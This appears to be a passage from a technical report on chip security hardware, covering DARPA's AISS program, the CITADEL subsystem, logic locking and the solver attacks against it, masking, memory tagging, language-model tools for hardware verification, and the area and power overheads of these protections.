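3. CITADEL activates one protected block at a time to read its PUF, keeping the others in reset so that they can't eavesdrop.
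4. It authenticates the chip and loads the keys that unlock the locked blocks.
5. It hands control to the main processor, which starts the applications.

The PUF consists of memory cells that settle into a 0 or a 1 at power-up, depending on tiny differences between chips. CITADEL combines the responses of all the protected blocks bit by bit with the XOR operation and hashes the result into a 256-bit identity:

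ChipID = SHA-256(PUF₀ ⊕ PUF₁ ⊕ … )

A single wrong bit in a response would change the hash completely, so the circuit first corrects errors, 16 bits at a time.

Raj and colleagues evaluated a version of CITADEL meant to protect against counterfeiting, over-production, reverse engineering and illegal recycling, which cover two of the four AISS attack surfaces. They write that detecting Trojans would "merely" require another plug-in block, yet they already credit CITADEL with Trojan detection in their comparison with other security architectures. Their implementation also includes defenses against an attacker with side-channel access, but they report no leakage measurements. In this version the main processor checks its own firmware, which is a notable gap for a root of trust, although they note that designers could move the check into CITADEL.

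The evaluation measures area, power and delay, and includes no attacks. Raj and colleagues decline to defend the particular PUF and locking scheme they used, which they expect attackers to break eventually. They claim that the framework makes both easy to replace. This is reasonable for an architecture paper, but it leaves the security side of the trade-off unmeasured.

### What CITADEL adds to a chip

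Raj and colleagues tested CITADEL on three host chip designs. They generated two with their own design software, a simple single-bus SoC for low-power connected devices and a more complex SoC with several buses. The third was the Common Evaluation Platform, an open design from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They synthesized the designs with a Synopsys tool for two old manufacturing processes, 250 nm and 45 nm. The figures are pre-layout estimates, and no foundry made the chips.

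The table combines the published figures with percentages calculated from the published areas.

| Host chip | Area at 45 nm without CITADEL | Added area at 45 nm | Overhead at 45 nm | Overhead at 250 nm | Published average, area | Published average, power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-bus SoC | 3.94 mm² | 0.76 mm² | 19.2% | 15.5% | 17.5% | 17.9% |
| Multi-bus SoC | 4.56 mm² | 0.76 mm² | 16.6% | 12.0% | 14.0% | 12.5% |
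| Common Evaluation Platform | 5.89 mm² | 0.76 mm² | 12.9% | 9.1% | 10.5% | 10.9% |

Raj and colleagues call this overhead "minimal", but an extra sixth of the chip's area would be a serious expense for the low-power devices they have in mind. The percentage is high partly because the host chips are small. The added area is the same in all three cases, so the overhead falls as the host grows. On a 100 mm² chip in the same 45 nm process, the subsystem would take up about 0.8% of the area.

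Most of the area and power goes to the small computer at CITADEL's center, mainly its processor core, internal bus and memory. A chip with only one protection would still need most of this hardware, while a second or third protection would add comparatively little. That supports Leef's idea of a shared security engine, at least for chips that need several protections. Designers could substitute a smaller processor core.

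The constant 0.76 mm² matches the area of CITADEL on its own to the last published digit in both processes. The paper's formula for total overhead also includes the wrappers and PUF cells spread through the host chip, whose area should vary with the number and type of protected blocks. The published totals therefore look like the sum of the host and the stand-alone subsystem, which would leave out the wrappers and PUF cells.

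Raj and colleagues estimated the wrappers' area separately, for a more recent 12 nm process. A wrapper adds 0.7% to the area of an AES-256 encryption block, 4.0% to a SHA-256 hashing block and 5.9% to a simple input/output controller. The controller has only about 9,300 gates, compared with 404,000 in the encryption block, so a few hundred extra gates increase its area noticeably. PUF cells add a further six gates per bit, so a 256-bit PUF adds 1,536 gates, equal to 0.4% of the encryption block but 16% of the input/output controller. Raj and colleagues expect designers to wrap only the blocks worth protecting, which would save a good deal of area.

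CITADEL also delays startup while it authenticates the chip and unlocks its blocks. Blocks with fewer input wires take longer to unlock, because the key enters through those wires in pieces over successive clock cycles. A serial port, for example, takes longer than the encryption block. Raj and colleagues describe the authentication and unlocking delays as negligible or minimal for identities of 128 to 512 bits and keys of 192 to 512 bits.

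Their software can generate CITADEL along with the host chip, so it is a working example of automatic assembly. It handles only bus-based designs with a single clock and reset signal, and Raj and colleagues do not describe searching many alternatives for the best design. In Leef's terms, the software is closer to assisted or automated composition than to optimization.

### From SHIELD to the Asset Management Infrastructure

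Northrop Grumman and IBM had a head start on their cloud service, the Asset Management Infrastructure (AMI), because they could build on SHIELD. SHIELD stands for "supply chain hardware integrity for electronics defense", according to All About Circuits. Leef's slides describe the SHIELD product as a chiplet, a small separate piece of silicon, with a root of trust, a key store, a radio and protection against tampering.

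SHIELD put the root of trust on a chiplet that can accompany a part without changing the part's design. AISS moved it onto the main chip, where it can also control startup and unlock circuits. Both need an off-chip record of identities, which is the part of SHIELD that an AMI could build on.

CITADEL also relies on a service called the AMI, and Raj and colleagues describe how it works in more detail than the AISS announcements do. It may differ from the system Northrop Grumman and IBM developed. A new chip first powers up at the test facility inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that gives it an encryption key. The chip computes its identity, encrypts it and sends it to the AMI. If the identity is already on record, the AMI does not register the chip. Otherwise, it stores the identity and blocks that chip from registering again. CITADEL then registers the secrets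 for the individual blocks.

The AMI also tracks each chip through five stages: manufacture and test, packaging, deployment, recall and end of life. Moving a chip to the next stage requires a separate 256-bit key. At the end of life, CITADEL erases everything except the record of the chip's stage, and the chip no longer starts normally.

This would stop a recycler from reselling a chip that its manufacturer had formally retired. It would do less against the trade Vasquez took part in, where suppliers pulled chips off scrap circuit boards. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that a device may skip the last stages, for example if the laptop it was in is crushed. If nobody retires a chip, its record still shows it as deployed, and it can start up as usual.

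The scheme depends on a trusted HSM as well as a trusted key service. Raj and colleagues assume that a dishonest test facility could destroy the module but not corrupt its communications. Without that assumption, the facility could intercept new identities and register counterfeits under them.

### The team that attacked the tools

AISS included a third team whose job was independent verification and validation. University of Maryland's *$4.96M for Maryland Researchers in DARPA AISS Semiconductor Security Project* (2020) gives its plans. The team's leader was the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS), a Defense Department research center affiliated with the university, with Warren Savage as principal investigator. Maryland's funding came to about a fifteenth of the $75 million that DARPA had expected to spend on AISS. Each group took one attack surface:

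| Group | Attack surface | Planned tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ankur Srivastava, University of Maryland | Malicious hardware | Insert various Trojans into designs and evaluate how well AISS detects them |
| Gang Qu, University of Maryland | Side channels | Try to extract keys from the security engine through power, timing, electromagnetic emissions, cache behavior and scan chains |
| Adam Porter, Fraunhofer USA | Supply chain | Attack the AMI and its blockchain |
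| Ramesh Karri, New York University | Reverse engineering | Try to unlock designs protected by logic locking and obfuscation |

Karri's group planned to test the locks with solver-based attacks, known as satisfiability (SAT) attacks. Attacking a given lock this way gives measurable results, such as whether the solver finds the key and how long it takes. Srivastava's tests could likewise produce a detection rate. The AISS cost function needed figures like these for its security terms, so the test team could in principle have supplied data for the optimizer as well as evaluating it.

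A detection rate applies only to the Trojans that Srivastava's group thought of inserting, and a lock that survives one family of solver attacks may fail against another. Side channels are harder to test at the stage where AISS planned to finish, because power use and emissions depend on the physical layout, which hardened RTL does not have yet. Qu's group could run attacks on a prototype or a simulation, but the result might not hold for the manufactured chip.

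The test team was independent of Synopsys and Northrop Grumman, but it also helped make the program work. Karri's group was to check that its own locking technology, ASSURE, worked with the AISS tools, and Srivastava was to evaluate third-party locking in the same way. Porter's group was to verify that new nodes running Hyperledger, a family of open-source blockchain software, could join the system alongside the AISS certificate authority. Maryland also ran the Google-hosted cloud environment where all 15 companies in the program collaborated. These arrangements are practical in a research program, but they make it harder to treat the team as a purely outside examiner.

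The Maryland announcement dates from December 2020, before the tests took place. The later sources on AISS, including SLPSK's list and DARPA's program page, contain no figures from the tests, so outsiders don't know how many planted Trojans the tools caught or whether Karri's solvers opened the locks.

### Language models for security verification

Since AISS began, researchers have found that they can also save specialists' time by having large language models do some of the checking. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) survey this work in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* and test the approach on an AI accelerator. They also work at the University of Florida, but acknowledge funding from the US National Science Foundation, not AISS.

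Security verification normally starts with a list of assets, the parts of a chip whose misuse would cause harm. Engineers then work out who might attack these assets and how, plan tests, and run simulations or formal proofs. Finally, they fix what they find. The survey covers language-model tools for every step:

| Step | Examples | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Find assets | LAsset | Extracts and refines a list of assets from SoC and IP designs |
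| Model threats | DIVAS, LASHED, ThreatLens | Match parts of a design to known types of weakness; LASHED combines a language model with conventional code analysis |
| Plan tests | SV-LLM, LLM4DV | Turn threats into test plans; LLM4DV uses feedback on untested behavior to write new tests |
| Write assertions | LISA, STELLAR, AssertionLLM | Write formal rules that a simulator or proof tool can check |
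| Find and repair bugs | BugWhisperer, MEIC | Locate, explain and repair errors in RTL, using the results of conventional tools |

An assertion might state that a secret key must never reach an output pin. If a tool writes an assertion too loosely, the check can pass no matter what the circuit does, even if the design is faulty. Hasan and colleagues therefore count generated assertions as useful only if they compile, run correctly and constrain the design.

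The survey describes how these tools work but gives no test designs, detection rates or miss rates for them, so engineers can't use it to decide which ones to trust. It reports that groups of prompted models repaired a set of security bugs better than earlier automated methods did. Models without special training did not write assertions well enough, which led one group to fine-tune its own. Hasan and colleagues consider test planning one of the most practical near-term uses, since engineers can review a plan before relying on it. Assigning weaknesses to the correct category and reasoning about large designs remain difficult.

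For their own case study, Hasan and colleagues used the NVIDIA Deep Learning Accelerator (NVDLA), an open-source AI accelerator design. They examined the module that receives configuration requests and forwards them to the rest of the accelerator. In an automated workflow, language-model agents listed the module's assets and identified a possible weakness, which was that the module might accept requests without checking the sender's privileges. The agents then wrote a test plan and the simulation code to run it.

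The tests sent 31 requests: four writes to units with direct access to memory, one read, a scan of 18 addresses and eight writes in quick succession. The module forwarded 30 of them to their destinations without a privilege check. It also accepted the remaining request, which was sent to an address with no unit behind it, and passed it to an internal dummy destination that the test setup did not monitor.

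A request to this module has 50 bits: 32 for data, 16 for the address and two for the type of request. None of them identifies the sender, so the module cannot check who sent the request. The signal that it is ready to accept requests is also permanently on. An engineer who suspected the weakness could have confirmed it by reading the code. The study shows that the agents could get from a design to a relevant, working test, but finding a subtle flaw that specialists had overlooked would be harder.

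Hasan and colleagues also limit their conclusion to the module, because a chip built around NVDLA may block untrusted senders before their requests arrive, which would make the missing check harmless. They recommend either adding such a barrier or including the sender's identity in each request. Whether untrusted senders are blocked would also matter for a governance feature with a similar configuration path, because any software that could reach the path could change the feature's settings.

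The case study also can't show what the agents missed, because nobody had planted known flaws in the module. Srivastava's planned test for AISS, which inserts Trojans and counts how many the tools detect, would also measure how much language-model tools miss.

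## Measured overhead of individual protections in research designs

CITADEL's published overhead covers a whole security subsystem, so a designer can't use it to estimate the overhead of a single protection. University groups have measured many protections separately, usually on much smaller circuits. Most of their figures are synthesis estimates, which a design tool calculates before the gates are placed and wired. Some groups run the design in hardware on an FPGA, but they count the FPGA's building blocks, which don't convert directly into chip area. Very few make a chip, and even fewer also make an unprotected version for comparison.

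### A locked gate and how solvers open it

Pearce and colleagues explain logic locking with a circuit that has three inputs, a, b and c, and one output:

o = (a AND b) OR c

To lock it, the designer inserts an XOR gate between the AND and the OR and connects the gate's second input to a key bit, k:

o = ((a AND b) XOR k) OR c

An XOR gate passes a signal unchanged when k is 0 and inverts it when k is 1, so the correct key here is 0.

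| a b c | Original output | Output with k = 0 | Output with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The wrong key spoils the four rows where c is 0. In the other four, the OR gate outputs 1 whatever the key is.

This lock is easy to open. An attacker who has a working chip can set all three inputs to 0, and the output is then the key bit. Without a working chip, the attacker can still read the key from the type of gate, because an XOR gate needs a 0 and its inverse, the XNOR gate, needs a 1. Designers let the synthesis tool merge the key gates with their neighbors to hide which type was used. But *Revisiting Logic Encryption* (Karn, Mankali and colleagues, 2025) points out that the tool's changes are local and predictable,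 so machine-learning models can often work back to the original gate.

Adding more key gates, placed so that they interfere with each other, stops an attacker from reading off the key one bit at a time. It doesn't stop a satisfiability solver, which uses a working chip's outputs to eliminate wrong keys. In a second example by Pearce and colleagues, a circuit with three key bits has eight possible keys, and three queries to the working chip are enough to find the right one. The attack also works at realistic key lengths. In *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography*, Aksoy, Munir and Akleylek (2026) locked four standard test circuits with 128 XOR or XNOR gates each, and a solver recovered the keys in between 19 seconds and 55 minutes.

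### Removing part of the function

Stripped-functionality logic locking, described by Yasin, Sengupta and colleagues in *Provably-Secure Logic Locking* (2017), defends against solvers by ensuring that each query eliminates only one wrong key. In the simplest version, the designer alters the circuit to give the wrong output for one secret input pattern, which serves as the key. A separate restore unit compares each input with the key and flips the output when they match.

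In the paper's three-bit example, the secret pattern is 110. The altered circuit gives the wrong output for 110 and the right output for the other seven inputs. With the correct key, 110, the restore unit fixes the error. With a wrong key such as 010, the error at 110 remains and the restore unit adds another at 010. Testing any input except 110 therefore rules out at most one key, and an unlucky attacker needs seven tests to find the right one. With a 128-bit key, the worst case takes too many tests to be practical.

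The weakness is that a wrong key barely affects the output. Even with the restore unit removed, the circuit fails on only one pattern, which may be good enough for a pirate. Yasin and colleagues therefore let the designer protect more patterns, which makes the circuit somewhat less resistant to solvers. In one version, protecting 128 patterns instead of one reduces the strength of a 128-bit key to 121 bits. With keys of 11 to 14 bits, which the solver could still break, the work required grew exponentially with key length, as they had predicted. With 32-bit keys on one circuit, the solver timed out after 48 hours on the versions that protected the fewest patterns. The claim for 128 bits rests mainly on the proof and the trend, because a timeout shows only that an attack takes more than two days.

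The paper's abstract reports overheads of 8% in area, 5% in power and 0.5% in delay, and mentions designs of more than 100,000 gates. These percentages are averages from synthesis, and only one of the ten test circuits is that large, while the others have about 8,000 to 31,000 gates. The detailed results vary a good deal, and the table also includes a chip that Yasin and colleagues had fabricated.

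| Design (65 nm process) | Evidence | Added area | Added power | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128-bit key, five smallest circuits | Synthesis | 28% | 50% | −2% |
| 128-bit key, five largest circuits | Synthesis | 10% | 6% | −5% |
| Patterns chosen by the designer, 64-bit security | Synthesis | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Patterns chosen by the designer, 128-bit security | Synthesis | 11% | 8% | −1% |
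| Arm Cortex-M0 microcontroller | Fabricated chip | 1.6% | 5.6% | 5.4% |

A negative delay means that the locked circuit is faster than the original. Removing part of the function gives the synthesis tool a slightly different circuit to optimize, and the result is sometimes better.

Yasin and colleagues made two versions of a small microcontroller chip with a Cortex-M0 processor and 64 KB of memory, one without a lock and one that combined the simplest version of their scheme with an older lock that disturbs the output more. Each lock had a 128-bit key. They locked the program counter, the register that holds the address of the next instruction. With the right key, the locked chip added two numbers correctly, and with a wrong one it went into an endless loop.

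The 1.6% area overhead follows from the chip's listed dimensions, but the accompanying text gives 2.16% without explaining the difference. The lock added about 9,650 square micrometers (0.0097 mm²), which is 1.6% of the whole chip but 9.8% of the logic area. The whole-chip percentage is lower because memory and connection pads, which the lock didn't change, occupy more than four-fifths of the chip. Yasin and colleagues don't explain how they obtained the power and delay figures, which may come from design tools rather than measurements on the finished chips.

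The solver failed to unlock the processor within 48 hours. Newer attacks instead use the circuit's structure to find the secret. Altering a circuit to fail on one pattern leaves traces of that pattern among the gates, and synthesis doesn't remove them all. Aksoy and colleagues ran such an attack on TTLock, which works the same way as the simplest stripped-functionality lock. They recovered 128-bit keys from their four circuits in times ranging from two and a half minutes to six hours. They did not attack the Cortex-M0 chip, but the 2017 tests are no longer reliable evidence that it is secure.

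### Adding a cipher to the lock

Aksoy and colleagues then proposed their own lock against overproduction and piracy. It keeps the altered circuit and the restore unit but puts a small cipher, SIMON, in front of them. The foundry builds a fixed input into the cipher. Given the right key, the cipher turns this input into the secret pattern that the restore unit uses to correct the circuit. A foundry that discovers the pattern still has to find a key that produces it, which a sound cipher makes impractical. Small look-up tables, whose contents are also part of the key, hide the wires between the cipher and the restore unit.

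Aksoy and colleagues synthesized this lock and older ones for the same four circuits in a 65 nm process, so the overheads can be compared. The percentages in the table are calculated from their published areas, powers and delays.

| Lock | Added area | Added power | Added delay | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 XOR or XNOR gates | −1.4% to 3.4% | −0.9% to 7.6% | −5.6% to 5.5% | Key found in 19 seconds to 55 minutes |
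| TTLock, 128-bit key | 0.8% to 7.4% | 0.8% to 4.3% | −6.0% to −0.7% | Key found in 2.5 minutes to 6 hours |
| SIMON cipher with 64-bit key | 1.6% to 106.1% | 102% to 1,038% | 51% to 73% | No key found in 3 days |

The locks with almost no overhead were all broken within hours. The one that was not broken doubled the area of the smallest circuit, and its 64-bit key is short by modern standards. Using a version of SIMON with a 96-bit key raises the overhead on that circuit to 241%.

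The 1.6% overhead measured on the largest circuit is probably too low. The cipher alone occupies 9,356 square micrometers, and the lock added about 10,000 to two of the smaller circuits. It added only 2,235 to the largest, less than the cipher's own area, so the synthesis tool must have saved space elsewhere when it reprocessed the circuit. If the lock had added 10,000 there too, the overhead would have been about 7%.

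The power and delay figures are probably too high. The cipher's input never changes and its key stays the same once loaded, so its gates would hardly switch while the chip runs, but the tool's power estimate seems to count them as active. For the same reason, the long path through the cipher matters mostly at startup, and designers could tell the tool to ignore it. Only a fabricated chip or a simulation of normal use would show how much power and delay the cipher actually adds.

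In *Implementing Homomorphic Encryption-Based Logic Locking in System-on-Chip Designs*, Ye and Ikeda (2026) added a logic lock to a RISC-V system running Linux on an FPGA. They placed it at the point where the processor switches from ordinary programs to the operating system's privileged mode. The user supplies only an encrypted key, which the lock combines with the signal without revealing the key. The locked system used 6.0% more look-up tables and 6.9% more registers, the basic parts of an FPGA.

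Unlocking takes 2.6 microseconds and happens at each switch. Programs that mainly calculate ran at about their original speed. File copying ran at 94.6% to 97.7% of its original speed, and the benchmark score for system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, dropped by 32.9%. Ye and Ikeda also had to modify the Linux kernel to wait for the lock. They estimate their version's strength at 41 bits, which is weak, but argue that it is harder to attack than that because the key changes at each startup. A stand-alone module with 83-bit strength needs 13,497 look-up tables, compared with 3,519 for the one they installed. Using it instead would raise the system's overhead from about 6% to about 24%.

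### Splitting a secret into shares

Masking protects against side-channel attacks by ensuring that the chip never processes the secret itself. *POLARIS* (2025) gives the standard definition. For protection of order d, the chip splits each secret bit x at random into d + 1 shares that combine to x under XOR:

x = x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ … ⊕ x₍d₊₁₎

To split a bit x into two shares, the chip draws a random bit r and stores r and x ⊕ r. The shares differ if x is 1 and match if x is 0. Either share alone is 0 half the time, whatever x is, so an attacker has to combine measurements of both to learn x.

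The chip also has to calculate without ever putting the shares back together. For an XOR of two secrets, it can XOR the first shares with each other and the second shares with each other, which takes two gates instead of one. An AND is more expensive, because every share of one secret has to meet every share of the other:

(a₁ ⊕ a₂) AND (b₁ ⊕ b₂) = a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁ ⊕ a₂b₂

Adding these four products in the wrong order could briefly expose a secret, so the circuit mixes in a fresh random bit. One AND gate becomes four AND gates and four XOR gates, and the chip needs a supply of random numbers. Designers usually have to add registers too, since signals that arrive at slightly different times can briefly recombine the shares, and these registers take up area and add clock cycles.

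According to *A New Tool to Find Lightweight (And, Xor) Implementations* (2026), the work needed to compute an AND gate grows roughly with the square of the number of shares, while the work for an XOR gate grows in proportion to it. Going from two shares to three raises the number of AND products from four to nine, and 32 shares need 1,024. As a rough rule, an attacker needs 2²ᵈ power recordings to defeat d shares, so doubling the shares quadruples the work for the AND gates but squares the attacker's work. However, AES, the most widely used encryption standard, took a minute on a large Intel processor when masked with 20 shares, 769 times as long as without protection. The tool therefore looks for versions of a cipher with as few AND gates as possible.

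Hardware measurements mostly concern first-order masking, which protects against attackers who analyze one share at a time. *Kalyna Block Cipher* (2026) covers circuits for a Ukrainian national standard cipher. The designers added masking to their smallest circuit, together with hiding, a family of methods that make the chip's power use harder to interpret. In synthesis estimates, area rose by a factor of up to 1.9, time per encryption by up to 1.5 and energy by up to 15.5. Hiding alone added little hardware. The designers also tried performing each calculation twice, which can reveal injected faults. Repeating it on the same hardware took less area than building a second copy but doubled the clock cycles.

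The area figure alone greatly understates this protection's overhead. If the three maximum values came from the same design, that design would draw about ten times as much power for one and a half times as long.

*Guarding the First Order* (2023) reports a masked AES design that needs no fresh random numbers while it runs and takes up 8,130 gate equivalents, where one gate equivalent is the area of a simple two-input gate. The unmasked AES-256 block that Raj and colleagues wrapped for CITADEL has about 404,000 gates, roughly 50 times as many. A compact design encrypts a little data at a time, while a large one can process much more, so an overhead percentage means little unless the baseline has the same speed.

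The overhead looks smaller still when measured against a whole processor. *CryptRISC* (2026) describes a RISC-V processor core with masked units for several ciphers, tested on an FPGA. It reports a modest increase in hardware and no change in the slowest signal path, which limits the clock speed. The largest cipher unit, for AES, takes 1,284 look-up tables. In a statistical test for leaks that compares power recordings, the results stayed within the usual threshold of ±4.5. The test detects many kinds of leak, but passing it doesn't prove that nobody can extract a key.

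Designers may also mask only part of a circuit to limit overhead. *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (2026) examines Adams Bridge, an accelerator for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Its designers left one arithmetic module unmasked, citing a 24% saving in area, and planned to mask it later. They also left some steps of the main calculation unmasked and relied partly on shuffling the order of operations. Their leakage test covered masking and shuffling together, and they did not report whether the unmasked steps leaked when tested alone. A buyer who saw only the overhead and the passed test might overestimate the chip's protection.

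### Identities, watermarks and Trojan defenses

Locking needs other protections to be useful, and most published overheads leave these out. If all copies of a chip open with the same key, one customer can pass it to the foundry, which can then unlock its surplus chips. Chakraborty, Jayasankaran and colleagues, in *Keynote*, a survey of logic locking, describe a protocol that prevents this:

1. The designer locks every chip with a common key and builds a public key into the design.
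2. At first power-up, a PUF or a random number generator gives the chip its own pair of keys.
3. The foundry sends the chip's new public key to the designer.
4. The designer encrypts the common key for that one chip, signs the message and sends it back.
5. The chip checks the signature, decrypts the common key and unlocks itself.

The chip therefore needs a PUF or a random number generator, a circuit for public-key cryptography and tamper-proof memory. The Cortex-M0 test chip had none of these and kept its keys in an ordinary register that software could write but not read. A 256-bit PUF of the kind CITADEL uses would have added about 3% to the 46,800 gates in the test chip's unlocked version, not counting error correction. The public-key circuit could well be larger than the lock.

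A watermark should add less overhead than locking because it only has to identify a stolen design, not prevent its use. One way to create a watermark is to add steps to a state machine, the part of a circuit that determines what happens next. Storing the current position takes six bits for a watermark of 50 steps and ten bits for one of 1,000, although the logic that produces the steps may grow faster. In the comparison by Chakraborty and colleagues, locking protects against a dishonest foundry but watermarking does not.

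Defenses against hardware Trojans either leave no room for one or look for its effects. *Obfuscated Built-In Self-Authentication with Secure and Efficient Wire-Lifting* takes the first approach. A normal layout has gaps between its gates where a foundry could hide extra circuitry. Built-in self-authentication fills these gaps with working, testable gates, so replacing them makes a test fail. The paper combines this with splitting the chip's manufacture between foundries, to protect the design from theft as well. On two encryption cores, it reports less than 13% extra power, less than 5% extra delay and no extra area, since the filler uses existing space. It puts the overhead of earlier methods at hundreds of percent.

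The US National Science Foundation's page for that paper also summarizes related work. One summary describes Mystic, a lock that adds false steps to a state machine and increases area by 5.1%, power by 8.1% and delay by 5.2% on average in synthesis at 45 nm. Another describes a generator that builds a lock and a watermark into the same state machine, which should add less overhead than building them separately, though the summary gives no figures. A third describes an attack in which a foundry inserts a Trojan that leaks the lock's stored key once the chip is running, so even a lock with high overhead may be worthless without some defense against Trojans.

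Watching for a Trojan requires adding monitors to the chip's internal connections. Their overhead depends on how many signals they observe and whether they can check them without delaying traffic. Salmon (2017), in *System Security Integrated Through Hardware and Firmware (SSITH)*, rated such monitoring as low in power but marked its effect on performance with a question mark.

### Memory tagging in SSITH

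Salmon was presenting SSITH, an earlier DARPA program that, like AISS, was concerned with building security into design tools. SSITH dealt with software that exploits weaknesses in hardware, such as a program that reads memory it isn't allowed to access. One proposed solution was tagging, in which the chip attaches a few extra bits, called a tag, to each piece of data and each instruction, and checks the tags against a set of rules whenever an instruction runs. For example, the chip could tag the memory that holds an encryption key and block any instruction without a matching tag from accessing it.

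Salmon showed 2017 figures from the defense contractor BAE Systems for an unoptimized, simulated design. Tagging reduced performance by less than 10%, increased power by less than 10% and increased area by about 100%. The simulated processor used 64-bit tags and four sets of rules, and ran a standard set of benchmark programs. SSITH's goals were a performance loss below 10%, no extra power and less than 30% extra area. The simulation met only the performance goal, but it predates the program and does not show what SSITH's teams later achieved.

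Tag length accounts for most of the added area. Salmon gave an area increase of 12% for 4-bit tags and 215% for 128-bit tags, with performance and power losses of around 10% in both cases. A straight line through these two points starts at about 5% with no tag bits and rises by about 1.6 percentage points per bit. One tag bit for every 64 bits of data would add 1/64, or 1.6%, to storage, which suggests that nearly all the extra area holds the tags and only a small part checks the rules. The line gives about 110% for 64-bit tags, close to BAE's figure. Shortening the tags is therefore the main way to reduce the added area, but shorter tags distinguish fewer kinds of data.

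Security hardware can also save power when it replaces software. Salmon cited data from Arm in which a dedicated circuit performed 3,850 RSA public-key operations per second, compared with 167 in software at the same power. A chip that has to check signatures anyway may therefore use less power if it includes the circuit.

### Fixed and proportional overhead

The lock with the SIMON cipher and the tags grow in different ways. The lock adds about 0.01 mm² whatever the size of the circuit around it. Tags add a share of the memory they cover, so their area grows with the chip. For a chip with an unprotected area A, a protection with a fixed part F and a proportional part p has an overhead of

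F / A + p

Only the first term shrinks as the chip grows. The table applies this to four hypothetical protections and three chip sizes, assuming the same manufacturing process. For simplicity, it treats the whole chip as subject to tagging.

| Protection | 0.01 mm² circuit | 0.6 mm² microcontroller | 800 mm² processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lock of 0.01 mm² | 100% | 1.7% | 0.001% |
| Security subsystem of 0.76 mm², like CITADEL at 45 nm | 7,600% | 127% | 0.1% |
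| 4-bit tags at 12% | 12% | 12% | 12%, or 96 mm² |
| 128-bit tags at 215% | 215% | 215% | 215%, or 1,720 mm² |

On the smallest circuit, even short tags seem to add much less overhead than the lock. On the large processor, the lock adds negligible overhead, while short tags take up more space than 100 complete CITADEL subsystems. The 128-bit tags would need more silicon than the processor they protect, so a designer would have to restrict them to a small part of the memory.

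A protection's overhead is fixed only if the chip needs just one copy. Yasin and colleagues locked a small, selected part of each test circuit. Locking 1,000 blocks separately on the large processor, each with its own cipher, would add about 10 mm², or 1.25%. The overhead of masking depends on how the chip uses AES. A masked AES block that checks firmware at startup is a fixed overhead, but a chip that encrypts all its memory traffic needs more AES blocks as traffic increases, and masking adds overhead to each one. The protection that Karn and colleagues proposed grows with the circuit, because it scrambles the type of every gate and adds a second circuit to correct the outputs.

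Delay overhead also shrinks little as chips get larger. A chip can run only as fast as its slowest signal path allows, so even a small lock on that path slows the whole chip. The Cortex-M0 chip grew by 1.6%, while the delay on its slowest path grew by 5.4%. Designers can avoid this by keeping protections away from critical paths, but the most valuable parts to lock often have to be fast.

### What small test circuits leave out

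Most locking papers use the same collections of test circuits, called ISCAS and ITC'99. Karn and colleagues chose them because earlier work mostly supports only these, and other circuits would make comparison difficult. The largest circuit that Yasin and colleagues used has about 111,000 gates, or perhaps 450,000 transistors, while the Nvidia GPU in Leef's slides has 54 billion transistors, about 120,000 times as many. The larger test circuits consist of copies of smaller ones. The largest contains eight small processors of two types, and four of the other nine circuits are also made of two or three copies of the same designs. Such circuits show how overhead changes with size, but they lack the variety of a real SoC.

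Researchers also often strip the circuits down to their combinational logic, the gates between one set of registers and the next, leaving out memory, connection pads and the network that distributes the clock signal. This inflates the percentage overhead of a small lock, as the difference between 9.8% and 1.6% on the Cortex-M0 chip shows. It also hides some overhead, such as the 7.6% increase in total wire length in that chip's finished layout, which can't be seen in a synthesis estimate made before layout.

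Very small overheads are hard to measure reliably. When Aksoy and colleagues added 128 key gates to their largest circuit, its area fell by 1.4%. Extra gates can't shrink a circuit, so the difference comes from the synthesis tool, which reaches a slightly different solution each time the input changes. A reported overhead of 1% on a circuit of this size could as easily be zero or 3%. Averaging many runs would help, and comparing the percentage with the absolute area of the added block is a quick check.

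Overhead also depends on the manufacturing process. The figures above come mainly from 65 nm and 45 nm processes, several generations behind those used for current AI accelerators. Ordinary gates shrink more from one generation to the next than memory cells and analog parts do. Designers can apply a lock's gate count to newer processes more safely than its share of power or its effect on speed.

Test circuits provide almost no information about engineering time. Yasin and colleagues' software locked its largest circuit in about 15 minutes, and a version that lets the designer choose the protected patterns took about two hours. For a commercial chip, engineers would also have to choose what to lock, connect the key storage, check the locked design against the original at every later step, and plan how to test chips that don't work until they are unlocked. Tight schedules limited Yasin and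 colleagues to fabricating only one version of their lock on their test chip.

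## Security hardware in chips already on sale

Companies that sell secure chips have to fit each protection into a real product, test it for years and manufacture it, work that laboratory studies leave out. They seldom publish what this costs. Two open-source roots of trust, OpenTitan and Caliptra, are exceptions because their designs and much of their history are public. Data-center GPUs with a protected mode are less open, but anyone who rents one can compare how long the same job takes with the mode on and off.

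### OpenTitan

Google started OpenTitan in 2018 with several partners, including lowRISC, the non-profit that now maintains the design. The first version, Earl Grey, is a separate security chip that sits beside a device's main processor. *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (Ciani et al., 2024) describes its startup, in which a small RISC-V processor runs code from read-only memory that checks the signature on the next piece of software before running it. Each piece then checks the next in the same way. One-time-programmable fuses hold the secrets from which the chip derives its keys, and separate circuits handle AES, hashing and public-key cryptography.

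The project's own history, on the website of OpenTitan, gives these dates:

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Google and its partners start the project |
| June 2023 | Designers freeze the RTL of Earl Grey |
| November 2023 | Tape-out |
| February 2024 | Validated chips |
| February 2025 | The chipmaker Nuvoton starts production |
| March 2026 | First Chromebooks with the chip |

The team took about five years to finish the RTL, and the first laptops shipped 33 months after that. A tool that met Leef's target for AISS would have shortened only the first period. The RTL for a similar chip would probably take less than five years today, since the partners were also working out how to develop security hardware in the open. A second version, Darjeeling, reached tape-out 23 months after the first.

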